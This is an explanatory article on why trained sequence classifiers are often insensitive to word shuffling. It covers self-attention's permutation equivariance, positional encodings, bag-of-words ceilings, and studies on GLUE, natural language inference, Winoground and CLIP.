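# When sequence models ignore order: shortcut learning, shuffled inputs and labels for whole sequences

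## Order, content and labels for whole sequences

A sequence model is a machine-learning system that takes an ordered list of elements as input, such as the words of a sentence, the frames of a video or the bases in a strand of DNA. Many sequence models give the whole list one label, such as whether a film review is positive or negative, or what activity a video shows. Much of the meaning of such inputs depends on order, but many trained models give nearly the same labels when the elements are shuffled.

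In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in text. They trained classifiers for tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English comprehension tests, on top of three related language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They kept only the examples a classifier had answered correctly, balanced the two possible answers so that guessing would score 50%, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. On five of the six yes-or-no tasks, between 75% and 90% of the correct answers stayed correct. One classifier labelled "the film's performances are thrilling" positive, with a confidence that rounds to 1.00, and did the same for three scrambled versions. On the sixth task, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to about 51%. The same pretrained model can therefore produce a classifier that depends heavily on word order or one that barely does,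 depending on the task.

The network inside such a classifier, called a sequence encoder, turns each element into a vector (a list of numbers), mixes information between the vectors, and passes a summary of them to a small final layer that picks the label. A global label is one label for the whole sequence, rather than a tag for each word or a prediction of the next word. A bag is the collection of elements and their counts, without their order; for text it is usually called a bag-of-words. A model is order-insensitive if rearranging the input changes its output little or not at all. It is permutation-invariant if its output is mathematically guaranteed to be identical for every rearrangement.

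Sun and Taylor (2026), in *Textual Data*, give two sentences with the same bag of words: "The dog bit her owner" and "Her dog bit the owner". Both are about a dog bite, so their topic label is the same. If the label instead records whether the dog that bit was "hers", the sentences form a minimal pair, meaning two inputs with the same bag but different correct labels, which can be separated only by word order. An n-gram is a run of n neighbouring words, and counting two-word runs is enough to distinguish these sentences, since "her dog" occurs in only one of them. Order within such short runs is called local order, and some ways of shuffling leave it partly intact.

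*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "shortcut" for decision rules that succeed on test data resembling the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. Its toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use location, so it scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the shapes were moved. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all separated the training pictures, so tests on similar pictures could not reveal which of them the network was using. When content alone determines a sequence's label, a rule that uses only the sequence's bag is the right way to do the task. Such a rule is a shortcut in this sense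 only if the intended rule needs order and the two rules give different labels for some inputs.

### When a bag is enough

The exact condition is a statement about probabilities. A bag is enough when, for every sequence that occurs,

P(label | sequence) = P(label | bag).

In other words, once the bag is known, the arrangement adds no information about the label. In *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference*, Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023) prove more generally that replacing an input with a summary leaves the lowest achievable average error unchanged, under every way of scoring errors, if and only if the label has the same probabilities given the summary as given the full input.

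If only accuracy matters, it is enough that every arrangement of a bag has the same most likely label. Suppose a bag occurs in two arrangements, and the label is "positive" with probability 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other. The equation fails, but "positive" is the most likely label for both. A classifier that sees only the bag therefore loses no accuracy, although it can't give each arrangement its correct probability.

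The condition is also a property of a dataset, since it concerns the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Sentiment might depend on the bag alone in a collection of blunt one-line reviews, but not in one full of phrases like "not bad, just long". A label that meets the condition is not necessarily easy to compute. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, discuss two labels for strings of the letters a and b: whether the number of a's is even, and whether the a's outnumber the b's. The bag determines both, but one simplified kind of transformer, in which each position attends only to the single highest-scoring position, can compute neither, even with information about positions.

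When the bag is not enough, one can still ask how far it goes. A standard result, which Bloch (2020) proves in *Bayes Classifiers*, is that no classifier can beat the rule of always choosing the most probable label given the input. The accuracy of that rule is the average, over inputs, of the largest label probability. With the bag in place of the input, the result gives a ceiling for every classifier that ignores order:

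best bag-only accuracy = the average over bags of the largest P(label | bag),

where each bag counts in proportion to how often it occurs.

Take a dataset with two labels in which the bag fixes the label in 90% of cases. The other 10% consist of minimal pairs with opposite labels, and both members of each pair are equally common. On the 90%, the largest label probability is 1. On the pairs it is 0.5, because the bag is the same and the answer is one label half the time and the other label the rest. The ceiling is

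0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

A classifier with no access to order can score 95%. If one member of each pair were three times as common as the other, its maximum score would rise to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 97.5%. A high score therefore isn't enough to show that a model used order. On a test of only the balanced pairs, a classifier without access to order would score 50%, while one that uses order correctly would score 100%.

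The same arithmetic applies to shuffling. Suppose a second classifier reads order and gets every answer right. If it uses content wherever content suffices and guesses on scrambled versions of the minimal pairs, about 95% of its answers will still be correct after shuffling. Shuffling changes none of the order-blind classifier's answers. The share of answers left unchanged therefore differs by only about five points between a model that has mastered the order-dependent cases and one that cannot detect order.

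For real data nobody knows the label probabilities, so the ceiling has to be estimated. Györfi and colleagues construct a statistical test of whether a summary loses anything, but the sample it needs grows very fast with the number of input dimensions, so the test is impractical for a vocabulary of thousands of words. An order-free baseline is more practical. This is a simple model that receives only the bag, such as a word count with one weight per word. Its expected accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, so a good score from a crude baseline shows that the ceiling is at least that high.

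### How order enters a network

Most current sequence encoders are transformers, which mix information between elements through self-attention. On its own, self-attention has no access to order. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a short, line-by-line proof of this.

Self-attention takes an input matrix X with one row per element and multiplies it by three learned weight matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V. It compares every query with every key, which gives a table of scores S = QKᵀ/√d, where d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns each row of S into positive weights that sum to one, giving a table A. The output is Y = AV, so each element's new vector is a weighted average of all the values. Rearranging the elements replaces X with ΠX, where Π is a permutation matrix, which only reorders rows.

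1. The learned weights treat every row alike, so the queries, keys and values become ΠQ, ΠK and ΠV.
2. The scores become (ΠQ)(ΠK)ᵀ/√d = ΠSΠᵀ. These are the old scores, with rows and columns in the new order.
3. Softmax works within each row, and each row holds the same numbers as before, so the weights become ΠAΠᵀ.
4. The output becomes (ΠAΠᵀ)(ΠV) = ΠAV = ΠY, because ΠᵀΠ is the identity matrix.

Each element keeps the same vector, but in a new row. This is called permutation equivariance, meaning that the outputs are reordered in the same way as the inputs. The other parts of a transformer layer process each row separately, so they preserve this property. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) extends it to any number of layers by induction.

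A label for a whole sequence needs a single vector, which is often the average of the rows. This average does not depend on the order of the rows. *Amortized Inference for Gaussian Process Hyperparameters of Structured Kernels* (2023) uses this property to build an encoder for unordered datasets. Averaging the rows of an equivariant model therefore gives the final layer the same vector for every ordering of the input, which makes the label invariant to order. Such a classifier must give the same label to all 3,628,800 orderings of a sentence of ten different words. The label is also invariant if the classifier reads it from a special end marker instead of an average. Lin and Barcelo define their transformers this way, and without position information these transformers recognise only sets of strings that contain every reordering of each member.

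Position information is anything that breaks this symmetry. It usually comes from position embeddings, which are vectors for each place in the sequence that the network adds to the vector of the element there. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) describe the common types in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. Some models learn the position vectors in training, and others compute them from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. A third type leaves the inputs unchanged and adjusts the attention scores according to the distance between two elements. Adding a matrix E of position vectors invalidates the first step of the derivation above. The proof needs rearranging the words to give Π(X + E), but it gives ΠX + E because the position vectors don't move with the words.

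Language models that write text from left to right use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The mask gives the model information about order even without position vectors. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proved that masked self-attention is not permutation-equivariant. How much of this information the model can use depends on its depth, as Irie (2025) explains in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* with the sequences (a, b, c) and (b, a, c). In the first layer, the last position attends to the same three elements in both sequences and computes the same output. But the first layer's output for a differs between the sequences, because a attends only to itself when it comes first and also to b when it comes second. The second layer at the last position therefore receives different inputs and can tell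 the sequences apart.

A one-layer model without position embeddings that reads its answer at a fixed final symbol cannot use the order of the symbols before that one. *Position Coupling* (2024) shows how this limits arithmetic. The problems 12 + 34 and 13 + 24 contain the same symbols but have different sums, 46 and 37, so such a model must begin both answers the same way. The paper includes code for computing the highest accuracy such a model can reach on addition, which gives a ceiling on a real task for models that use only which symbols appear and how often. The limit depends on where the model reads its answer. Averaging over all positions would preserve some information about order even with one layer, because the earlier positions draw on different parts of the sequence.

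Haviv and colleagues tested the effect of the mask at scale. They trained language models of 1.3 billion parameters with and without position embeddings and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. The causal model reached 13.10 without position embeddings and 13.05 with learned ones. A masked language model, which fills in blanks and attends in both directions, has no causal mask, and its perplexity was 147.18 without position embeddings and 4.06 with them. The causal model also relied on the word order it had recovered. When the researchers shuffled the words before a randomly chosen token, the average loss in predicting that token rose from about 4 to about 11. Some developers now leave out position embeddings on purpose. *NVIDIA Nemotron Parse 1.1* (2025) describes a document-reading model whose decoder has none.

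Recurrence is the oldest of these routes. A recurrent network reads one element at a time and updates a running state, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), so reading a and then b generally produces a different state from reading b and then a. Irie points to linear attention as an exception. It looks recurrent, but its state is a running sum to which each element adds its own term. The sum is the same in any order, so a single layer of linear attention is as insensitive to order at the last position as the masked layer above.

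An ordinary recurrent network can also come to ignore order in training, if it learns to add up evidence word by word. A transformer with position embeddings can do so by learning weights that cancel them. Cirrincione proves that training to the lowest possible loss gives every position its own vector, but the theorem assumes, among other things, that swapping positions makes the loss worse, and the paper notes that this assumption fails for tasks a bag of words can solve. Architecture guarantees that a model ignores order only if the model has no position information at all. Other models have to be examined after training, and the reasons training so often favours content over order involve data and objectives as well as design.

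### The permutation test and three explanations

The basic permutation test runs a model trained on ordered data on each test input, both in the original order and shuffled, and compares the results. If they hardly differ, the model is insensitive to order on that data, although the kind of shuffle and how much the label depends on order both limit what one can conclude.

There are three competing explanations for such a result. The first is that the model gets its answers from a shortcut and has not learned the structure of its data. The second is that the label never depended on order, so a model that ignores order is doing what the task requires. The third is that the model does represent order internally, but the test doesn't detect this because it measures only the final answer.

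## The view that models unaffected by shuffling have not learned structure

The first explanation rests on the fact that word order carries much of a sentence's meaning, so anyone who understands a sentence must take in its order. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) argue in *UnNatural Language Inference* that understanding a sentence requires knowing its syntax, and that a model that knows syntax must at least respond to changes in word order. By their reasoning, a model that gives the same confident answer to a scrambled sentence fails this minimum test, so its high benchmark scores must come from something other than understanding.

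They add that, on one standard account in the philosophy of language, understanding a sentence means knowing what the world would have to be like for it to be true. A badly scrambled sentence doesn't describe any state of the world, so it is neither true nor false and nothing follows from it. Pham and colleagues conclude that a system that truly understands language should respond to scrambled input with a label that amounts to a rejection, such as "not a duplicate", or guess at random if the task has no such label.

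### Shuffling the words of one sentence

Pham and colleagues designed their GLUE experiments to test this prediction. They used six yes-or-no tasks and a seventh that involves rating the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. They fine-tuned their three pretrained networks for each task by training them further on its examples. For the yes-or-no tasks, they kept only examples that the classifier had answered correctly, so accuracy before shuffling was 100%. They averaged the results over ten shuffles and the three networks.

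To compare tasks, they defined a sensitivity score,

s = (100 − p) / (100 − b),

where p is the percentage of answers still correct after shuffling and b is the percentage that random guessing would get right, here 50. The score is 0 if every answer stays correct and 1 if accuracy falls to chance. On QNLI, which asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question, 89.42% of answers survived, so s = 10.58/50 = 0.21. On CoLA, the grammar task, 50.69% survived, and s = 0.99.

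| Task | What the classifier decides | Correct after shuffling all words | s | Correct after swapping two nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatically acceptable? | 50.69% | 0.99 | 71.75% |
| RTE | Does the sentence follow from the passage? | 75.69% | 0.49 | 85.86% |
| QQP | Are the two questions duplicates? | 83.19% | 0.34 | 86.90% |
| MRPC | Are the two sentences paraphrases? | 83.89% | 0.32 | 96.51% |
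| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | 84.04% | 0.32 | 97.78% |
| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 89.42% | 0.21 | 94.31% |

On the similarity task, the correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.897 to 0.878.

The CoLA classifiers correctly labelled most shuffled sentences unacceptable. But half of the original sentences were unacceptable too, so about half of the answers still matched the original labels. A model can therefore score near 1 by consistently rejecting shuffled sentences as well as by guessing.

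Swapping two nouns is a harder test, because the sentence usually stays grammatical but often changes meaning. A passage in QNLI says that Phillips managed Apollo until the first Moon landing. A RoBERTa classifier judged, with confidence 0.99, that this passage answers the question "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" Errors like this support the first view better than any result on randomly shuffled words, since the question is well formed and the passage doesn't answer it. The percentages in the last column are harder to interpret, because Pham and colleagues compared the model's answers with the original labels, and swapping two nouns in a film review seldom changes whether the review is favourable.

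Pham and colleagues also looked for what the classifiers were using instead of order. One tool was LIME, which estimates each word's contribution to an answer by hiding words at random and measuring how the classifier's confidence changes. On CoLA, shuffling reduced the average contribution of a word by 0.036, on a scale from −1 to 1. On four of the other tasks the change was only about 0.008, so each word counted for nearly as much in a scrambled sentence as in an ordinary one. Among film reviews that a classifier labelled correctly through five shuffles, the most important word was often in a dictionary of positive and negative words. The review was always positive when that word was positive, and negative 94.4% of the time when it was negative. They estimate that a single word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of the reviews.

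For QNLI, the researchers found that 15 of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads, units that each compute their own pattern of attention, linked similar words in the question and the passage, such as "manage" and "managed", wherever they appeared. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 75.54%, while disabling 15 random heads reduced it only to 96.96%. Guessing would score 50%, so the word-matching heads accounted for about half of the classifier's advantage over chance. This is stronger evidence than the LIME scores because the researchers intervened on the network and its answers changed.

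If these classifiers lacked something the tasks require, making them more sensitive to word order should improve their accuracy. Pham and colleagues tried this by training RoBERTa to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped before fine-tuning it on each task. Sensitivity scores rose by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, but accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed. On average, it rose by one percentage point on RTE and by less than 0.15 points on three other tasks, and it fell by 0.28 points on film reviews. Pham and colleagues present this as an improvement, but gains this small suggest that using order helped little on these tasks.

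### Scrambled premises and hypotheses

Sinha and colleagues studied natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They made 100 scrambled versions of each premise-hypothesis pair, shuffling both sentences so that no word kept its original place.

They described three hypothetical models in advance. Model A treats scrambled sentences as meaningless and always answers "neutral". Model B processes them but cannot interpret them, so it picks each label a third of the time. One might expect either response from a system that is sensitive to order. Model C is a bag-of-words model, which ignores order and so gives every scrambled version the same label as the original.

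The researchers measured permutation acceptance, the share of a pair's scrambled versions to which a model gives the original pair's correct label. They then counted the pairs for which a model gave at least one scrambled version that label. On MultiNLI, a standard inference dataset, the larger version of RoBERTa labelled 90.6% of ordinary pairs correctly, but it labelled at least one scrambled version correctly for 98.7% of them. On part of ANLI, a set of examples that people wrote to defeat such models, the figures were 45.6% and 89.7%. The model therefore mislabelled many pairs in their original order but labelled at least one scrambled version of them correctly.

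These figures are less striking than they look because each pair gets 100 attempts. Model B, which guesses, would almost certainly get at least one right, with probability 1 − (2/3)¹⁰⁰. The corrected errors have a similar explanation. Among the MultiNLI pairs that RoBERTa first got wrong and then got right at least once, 38% of the scrambled versions received the correct label, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Nobody could use shuffling to improve a model this way, because finding a correctly labelled version requires knowing the answer, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge.

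Other results distinguish RoBERTa from a guesser. When it had labelled the original pair correctly, it gave the same label to 71% of the scrambled versions on average. The figure would be 33% for Model B and 100% for Model C. InferSent, an older recurrent network, was closer to a bag of words, at 84%. Preserved local word order explains only part of this. Acceptance rose with the number of neighbouring word pairs that survived a shuffle, but it was still 66% among the versions that kept the fewest. RoBERTa was also very confident in the answers it got right on scrambled text, whereas a model that got no information from the input should spread its probability over the three labels.

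Sinha and colleagues also tried to fix this by fine-tuning RoBERTa on both normal and scrambled pairs, rewarding it for being maximally uncertain about the scrambled ones. The share of MultiNLI pairs with at least one accepted scrambled version fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal pairs went from 90.5% to 90.8%. The network could evidently learn to detect scrambled text. As with the extra training on swapped words, this sensitivity was easy to add but brought little benefit on the benchmark.

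### Captions with the same words in a different order

Pictures allow a cleaner test, because a picture can show which of two word orders is correct. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has 400 examples, each with two images and two captions made of the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The text score is the share of examples in which a model picks the right caption for each image, and the image score is the share in which it picks the right image for each caption. The group score is the share in which it does both. Crowdworkers had a group score of 85.5%. Random scores would give 16.7%, and all 19 model versions in the study did worse than that. CLIP, a widely used model that encodes images and text separately and compares the resulting vectors, scored 8%.

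Models can fail this test for reasons other than insensitivity to order. Most of the models had a group score of zero when both images came from the same photo series, which Thrush and colleagues interpret as the models always scoring one image higher, whatever the caption. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual or nearly ungrammatical captions.

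Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, built a larger and narrower benchmark with more than 50,000 cases. In its relation test, a model chooses between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The attribution test swaps descriptions, so a crouched cat beside an open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door. In the order tests, the model chooses between the original caption and four rearrangements of it, so guessing scores 20%.

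CLIP scored 62% on attribution, where guessing would give 50%, and was only slightly above chance on relations. Another model, BLIP, reached 88% on attribution but did little better than CLIP on relations. A third, Flava, scored about 25% on relations. A model that ignored order would give both captions the same score and get half of the cases right by breaking ties at random, so Flava must have responded to the order and usually preferred the wrong caption. CLIP's 46% and 59% on the two order tests are also well above the 20% that guessing would give.

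Yuksekgonul and colleagues then asked why earlier evaluations had missed these failures. Researchers usually tested such models on retrieval, which means finding the caption that belongs to an image, or the reverse, in a large collection. When the team shuffled every word in the captions of COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, the share of images for which CLIP ranked a correct caption first fell from 50% to 34%. For BLIP it fell from 81% to 69%. The team describes the losses across its shuffles as marginal, which understates CLIP's loss of about a third of its correct first choices. Still, 34% is far above chance among thousands of captions. The words alone often identify the right caption because few others mention the same things.

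The same reasoning applies to training. CLIP compares every image in a batch with every caption and learns to score the true pairs higher than the rest. If the competing captions nearly always contain different words, the model can do well without learning what word order means. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this a shortcut, in the sense used by Geirhos and colleagues.

They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, adding false captions and similar images that a model could not rule out from words alone. For each caption, they added a false one with two nouns, adjectives or phrases exchanged, and they added images that closely resembled those in the batch. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations, from 62% to 71% on attribution, and from 46% to 86% and 59% to 91% on the two order tests, with no substantial loss on ordinary image classification and retrieval. Most of the gain came from these additions.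 Averaged over the individual relations, accuracy was 64% after fine-tuning on COCO without them and 80% with them.

That breakdown also raises a doubt about what the model learned. Accuracy rose from 47% to 99% on "wearing" and from 57% to 100% on "eating", but stayed at about 50% on "to the left of" and fell from 56% to 29% on "behind". People wear shirts, not the reverse, so a model can often choose the right "wearing" caption from the text alone. The text doesn't show which of two objects is on the left. Accuracy therefore rose most where knowing which word orders are plausible would be enough, and didn't rise where the model had to check the order against the picture.

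### Whether a good model should reject scrambled text

The shuffling results count against a model only if a better model would have rejected the scrambled text or guessed. This premise is weaker than it seems because a scrambled sentence has no agreed correct label. Sinha and colleagues concede that the inference task is technically undefined for scrambled pairs, yet both studies compare the models' answers with the label of the original sentence.

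Random guessing is also a poor strategy for a reader who has to answer. If the words alone make one label more likely, the reader should choose that label. Someone who has to call "thrilling the are performances film's" positive or negative should say positive. Random guessing does as well as any other strategy only if the words, without their order, give no information about the label, as in a balanced set of minimal pairs. Rejecting the input makes more sense when the task offers that option, but "neutral" and "not a duplicate" are claims about what two sentences mean, not ways to mark the input as unreadable.

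People often recover the meaning of disordered text. Pham and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study by Mollica and colleagues, in which scrambled sentences produced as strong a response as normal ones when words that belong together stayed close. They also cite work by Gibson and colleagues showing that people can disregard word order when one interpretation is much more plausible than another. Reliance on order also varies between languages. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) notes that Hungarian, Japanese and Latin allow much freer order than English.

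The experiments on inference partly support the opposite conclusion. Sinha and colleagues gave 200 scrambled pairs to two experts, who chose the original label 58% and 38% of the time, with chance at 33%. They also report that untrained crowdworkers in a separate study by Gupta and colleagues scored no higher than about 35% on altered pairs. RoBERTa had labelled all 200 pairs correctly, but only because the researchers had selected pairs that it got right. Its average is a fairer comparison. When RoBERTa was right about the original pair, it labelled 71% of the scrambled versions correctly, and the better expert scored 65% on pairs from that group. These figures are only roughly comparable because they cover different scrambled versions, but they don't suggest a large gap.

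The premise matters much less when the altered text is still well formed. "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" has a definite meaning, and so do both captions in a Winoground example. Errors on these inputs are errors by any standard, so swaps and minimal pairs support the first view better than random shuffles do. High confidence on scrambled text is intermediate evidence, because the confidence is reasonable when a word like "thrilling" settles the answer but hard to defend when the correct answer depends on who did what to whom.

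### Newer language models and CLIP encoders

All the networks in these experiments date from 2022 or earlier and are small by current standards. Even for models of that generation, the results depend heavily on the task. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tested multilingual relatives of BERT and RoBERTa on predicting missing words, the task they were pretrained on. Fully scrambling the sentence brought accuracy close to zero in every language, including Russian, whose case endings mark much of what English expresses through word order. Scrambling also makes text ungrammatical, so the loss isn't due to order alone. But an encoder that had learned nothing about structure would not fail so completely on scrambled text.

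Large language models show a similar contrast. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had OLMo-3.1, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3.1 write out their reasoning on hard problems, then shuffled all the words and made each model answer immediately. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, OLMo scored 78.0% with its original reasoning and 77.7% with the shuffled words. DeepSeek was also unaffected, while GPT-OSS fell from 91% to 62%. On programming problems, OLMo dropped from 55.9% to 0.25%, and the other two models also lost much of their accuracy. The mathematics answers are single integers that usually appear somewhere in the reasoning, whereas a program is an ordered text. The experiment tests how well a model extracts an answer from reasoning it has already done, which is easier than understanding a scrambled question.

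The OLMo result on mathematics did not depend on instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. The version without it scored 78.3% on the shuffled reasoning. When Chen and colleagues inserted false answers three times as often as the true one, accuracy did not change. So even without the original order, the models did more than pick the most frequent number.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' internal vectors to measure how far two models agree about which sentences are similar. Agreement was 0.47 when both models were given normal sentences and 0.44 when one was given paraphrases. It fell to 0.22 when one was given scrambled sentences, about the same as for lists of words. Scrambling made almost no difference in the first layer, but its effect grew in later layers. A model can be affected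 by order without being able to restore it. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) scrambled fixed expressions, which have one conventional order, because an ordinary scrambled sentence may have several valid reconstructions. Models often explained the meaning of these expressions correctly but failed to put the characters back in sequence.

Large multimodal models now do much better on Winoground, but CLIP-type models have hardly improved. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports a group score of 69.75% for GPT-4.1, which its developer has since replaced several times. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports scores of 10.75% and 13.25%, both below chance, for two versions of SigLIP 2, a recent successor to CLIP.

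Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score understates what these models can do. They propose asking only whether the two correct pairings have a higher total score than the two incorrect ones:

s₁₁ + s₂₂ > s₁₂ + s₂₁,

where sᵢⱼ is the model's score for image i with caption j. Guessing now succeeds half of the time. If a model favours the first image regardless of the caption, the extra amount appears in both s₁₁ and s₁₂ and cancels out. Under this rule the original SigLIP rises from 10.25% to 67%, and GPT-4.1 to 91.38%. A text encoder with no access to order would give both captions the same vector, and the two sides would always be equal. SigLIP's 67% is therefore evidence that its caption vectors contain some usable information about order, although it is only 17 points above chance. GPT-4.1's result is above the human score of 85.5%, but the comparison is uneven. The crowdworkers judged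 one image and one caption at a time, while the new rule uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one image.

In ordinary searches, CLIP's text encoders still behave much like bags of words. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, ran 190 queries on about a million video frames with seven CLIP-type models. Reducing a query to its nouns or keywords changed the ranking of results more than shuffling the words did. However, they shuffled only these shortened queries, and the order of a list of nouns carries little meaning. Trivial edits such as adding a full stop also changed the rankings, and by more than one would expect from how little they moved the query's vector.

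That result suggests that sensitivity to order is an unreliable sign of understanding, since a model can also react to order when it should not. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) swapped the first two sentences of long image captions, which does not change what they describe. Retrieval got worse for all four CLIP-type models, and SigLIP 2 had the largest drop, 8.5%. *The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) found similar effects in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are also old models now. The task was to predict which of two candidate answers a human judge would prefer. Reversing the order of the answers lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.53 to 0.50 for GPT-4o and from 0.56 to 0.51 for GPT-4o mini.

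Small differences like these need a control, because a language model can give different answers when the same prompt is repeated. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) therefore measures how often answers change when the order changes, and subtracts how often they change when the same input is repeated.

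## The view that many labels do not depend on order

When a label depends only on which tokens appear and how often, a model that changes its prediction when they are rearranged only adds errors. People who favour the second explanation can therefore accept almost every shuffling result and still deny that the models failed. They think the models learned what the labels required, and that it was a mistake to treat high scores on those labels as evidence of grammatical understanding.

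Some labels, such as the topic of a report about a dog bite, are too coarse for word order to matter. Other labels depend on order in principle, but the reordered sentences that would have a different label hardly ever occur. For example, the words of "the horse is eating the grass" can also form "the grass is eating the horse", but people have little reason to write that.

Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) argue in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* that such alternatives are rare in general. They built a search procedure that looks for the ordering of a bag of words to which a language model assigns the highest probability. They found that the words of a sentence, in GLUE and in various genres of English, can rarely be rearranged into another sentence with substantially different information. If so, the bag usually comes close to determining the whole message as well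 as the label, and minimal pairs like those in Winoground are exceptions that someone has to construct deliberately.

### Classifiers that average word vectors

Evidence for this view is older than BERT. In the early 2010s the leading sentence classifiers included recursive networks, which combine word vectors along a sentence's parse tree. Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*, compared them with a much simpler design, the deep averaging network. This network is permutation-invariant because it averages the vectors of all the words in a text, then passes the average through a few ordinary network layers to produce a label.

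On sentences from film reviews, the averaging network told positive from negative with 86.3% accuracy, and the best tree-based network reached 86.9%. A convolutional network, which reads short runs of neighbouring words, reached 88.1%, but each pass through the training data took 18 times as long. With five ratings instead of two, the best tree-based network beat the averaging network by more, 50.6% to 47.7%.

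Averaging without the extra layers scored only 83.6% on the positive-or-negative task. The layers help because changing "loved" to "despised" barely moves the average word vector of a long sentence, and each layer can enlarge that small difference. Earlier studies compared tree-based networks with shallow bag-of-words models, so the gains they attributed to grammar came partly from depth.

Ignoring grammar could be an advantage. On trivia questions, the averaging network scored 71.8% and a tree-based network 73.7%. When Iyyer and colleagues added sentences from Wikipedia to the training data, the averaging network's score rose to 77.1% and the tree-based network's only to 73.9%. They suggest the tree-based network gained little because Wikipedia sentences are structured differently from quiz questions.

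*Baseline Needs More Love* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to 17 datasets. Its main order-free model combined the average of the word vectors with the largest value in each dimension. The model did best at classifying topics, with 73.5% accuracy on questions from Yahoo! Answers and 92.7% on news articles. An LSTM, a common recurrent network, scored 70.8% and 86.1%. The LSTM figures came from an earlier paper, so differences in tuning and word vectors may explain part of the gap.

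On sentiment, however, the order-free model did slightly worse than models that use word order. It scored 93.8% on Yelp reviews, compared with 94.7% for the LSTM and 95.7% for a 29-layer convolutional network. Shen and colleagues also tested a version that averages the vectors within short windows of neighbouring words before taking the largest values. Which words share a window depends on the text's order, so this model keeps some local order. It scored 95.8% on the Yelp reviews but did no better than the order-free model on topics. They give the example of "not really good" and "really not good", which contain the same words but differ in how negative they are.

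### BERT without word order

The averaging networks used one fixed vector per word. In *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, Hessel and Schofield (2021) asked how well a pretrained transformer could do, also without word order. They fine-tuned BERT on GLUE with the words of every text in random order, reshuffled the training texts on each pass, and tested it on shuffled texts. A random order carries no information about the label, so this provides an order-free baseline that still has BERT's knowledge of words.

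Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 79.8% on MultiNLI, the inference dataset that Sinha and colleagues scrambled; from 90.6% to 86.2% on QNLI; and from 89.1% to 87.5% on duplicate questions. Averaged word vectors scored only 56.0% on MultiNLI, so that crude baseline had understated the accuracy possible from a bag of words by more than 20 points. Only the grammar task showed a large drop, from 50.7 to 14.3 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 100.

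Estimates of how many labels can be predicted without word order are also higher when the model is retrained on shuffled text than when text is shuffled only at test time. Pham and colleagues calculated from their experiments that a model could predict at least 65% of the labels in five GLUE tasks with one sentence shuffled. BERT retrained on shuffled text averaged 79% on the same five tasks. A classifier that has only seen ordinary sentences may misclassify shuffled ones because they are unfamiliar, even when the words alone are enough to predict the label.

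Hessel and Schofield call the losses on most tasks minimal, but that understates the loss on film reviews, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 86.7% and errors nearly doubled. Some of the loss may be unrelated to order, because the researchers also removed punctuation and capital letters. On a set of inference problems sorted by linguistic phenomenon, the shuffled model lost all its ability on double negation, where its correlation with the correct answers fell from 0.32 to −0.04. The correlation stayed at 0.39 on problems about predicate-argument structure, which includes who did what to whom.

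Institutions may sometimes release only a bag of words. HathiTrust, a digital library with 16 million historical volumes, distributes word counts for books whose text is under copyright, and hospitals may be unable to publish transcripts. Hessel and Schofield therefore tested three sensitive tasks. With shuffled text, BERT's F1 score for detecting offensive posts fell only from 84.1 to 83.4, and its accuracy in predicting controversial Reddit posts from 65.2% to 64.1%. Its accuracy in sorting medical transcripts into 40 categories rose from 30.1% to 34.3%, and averaged word vectors reached 39.4%. Hessel and Schofield report that every loss was below 1%, but RoBERTa's score fell by 3.6 points on the Reddit task.

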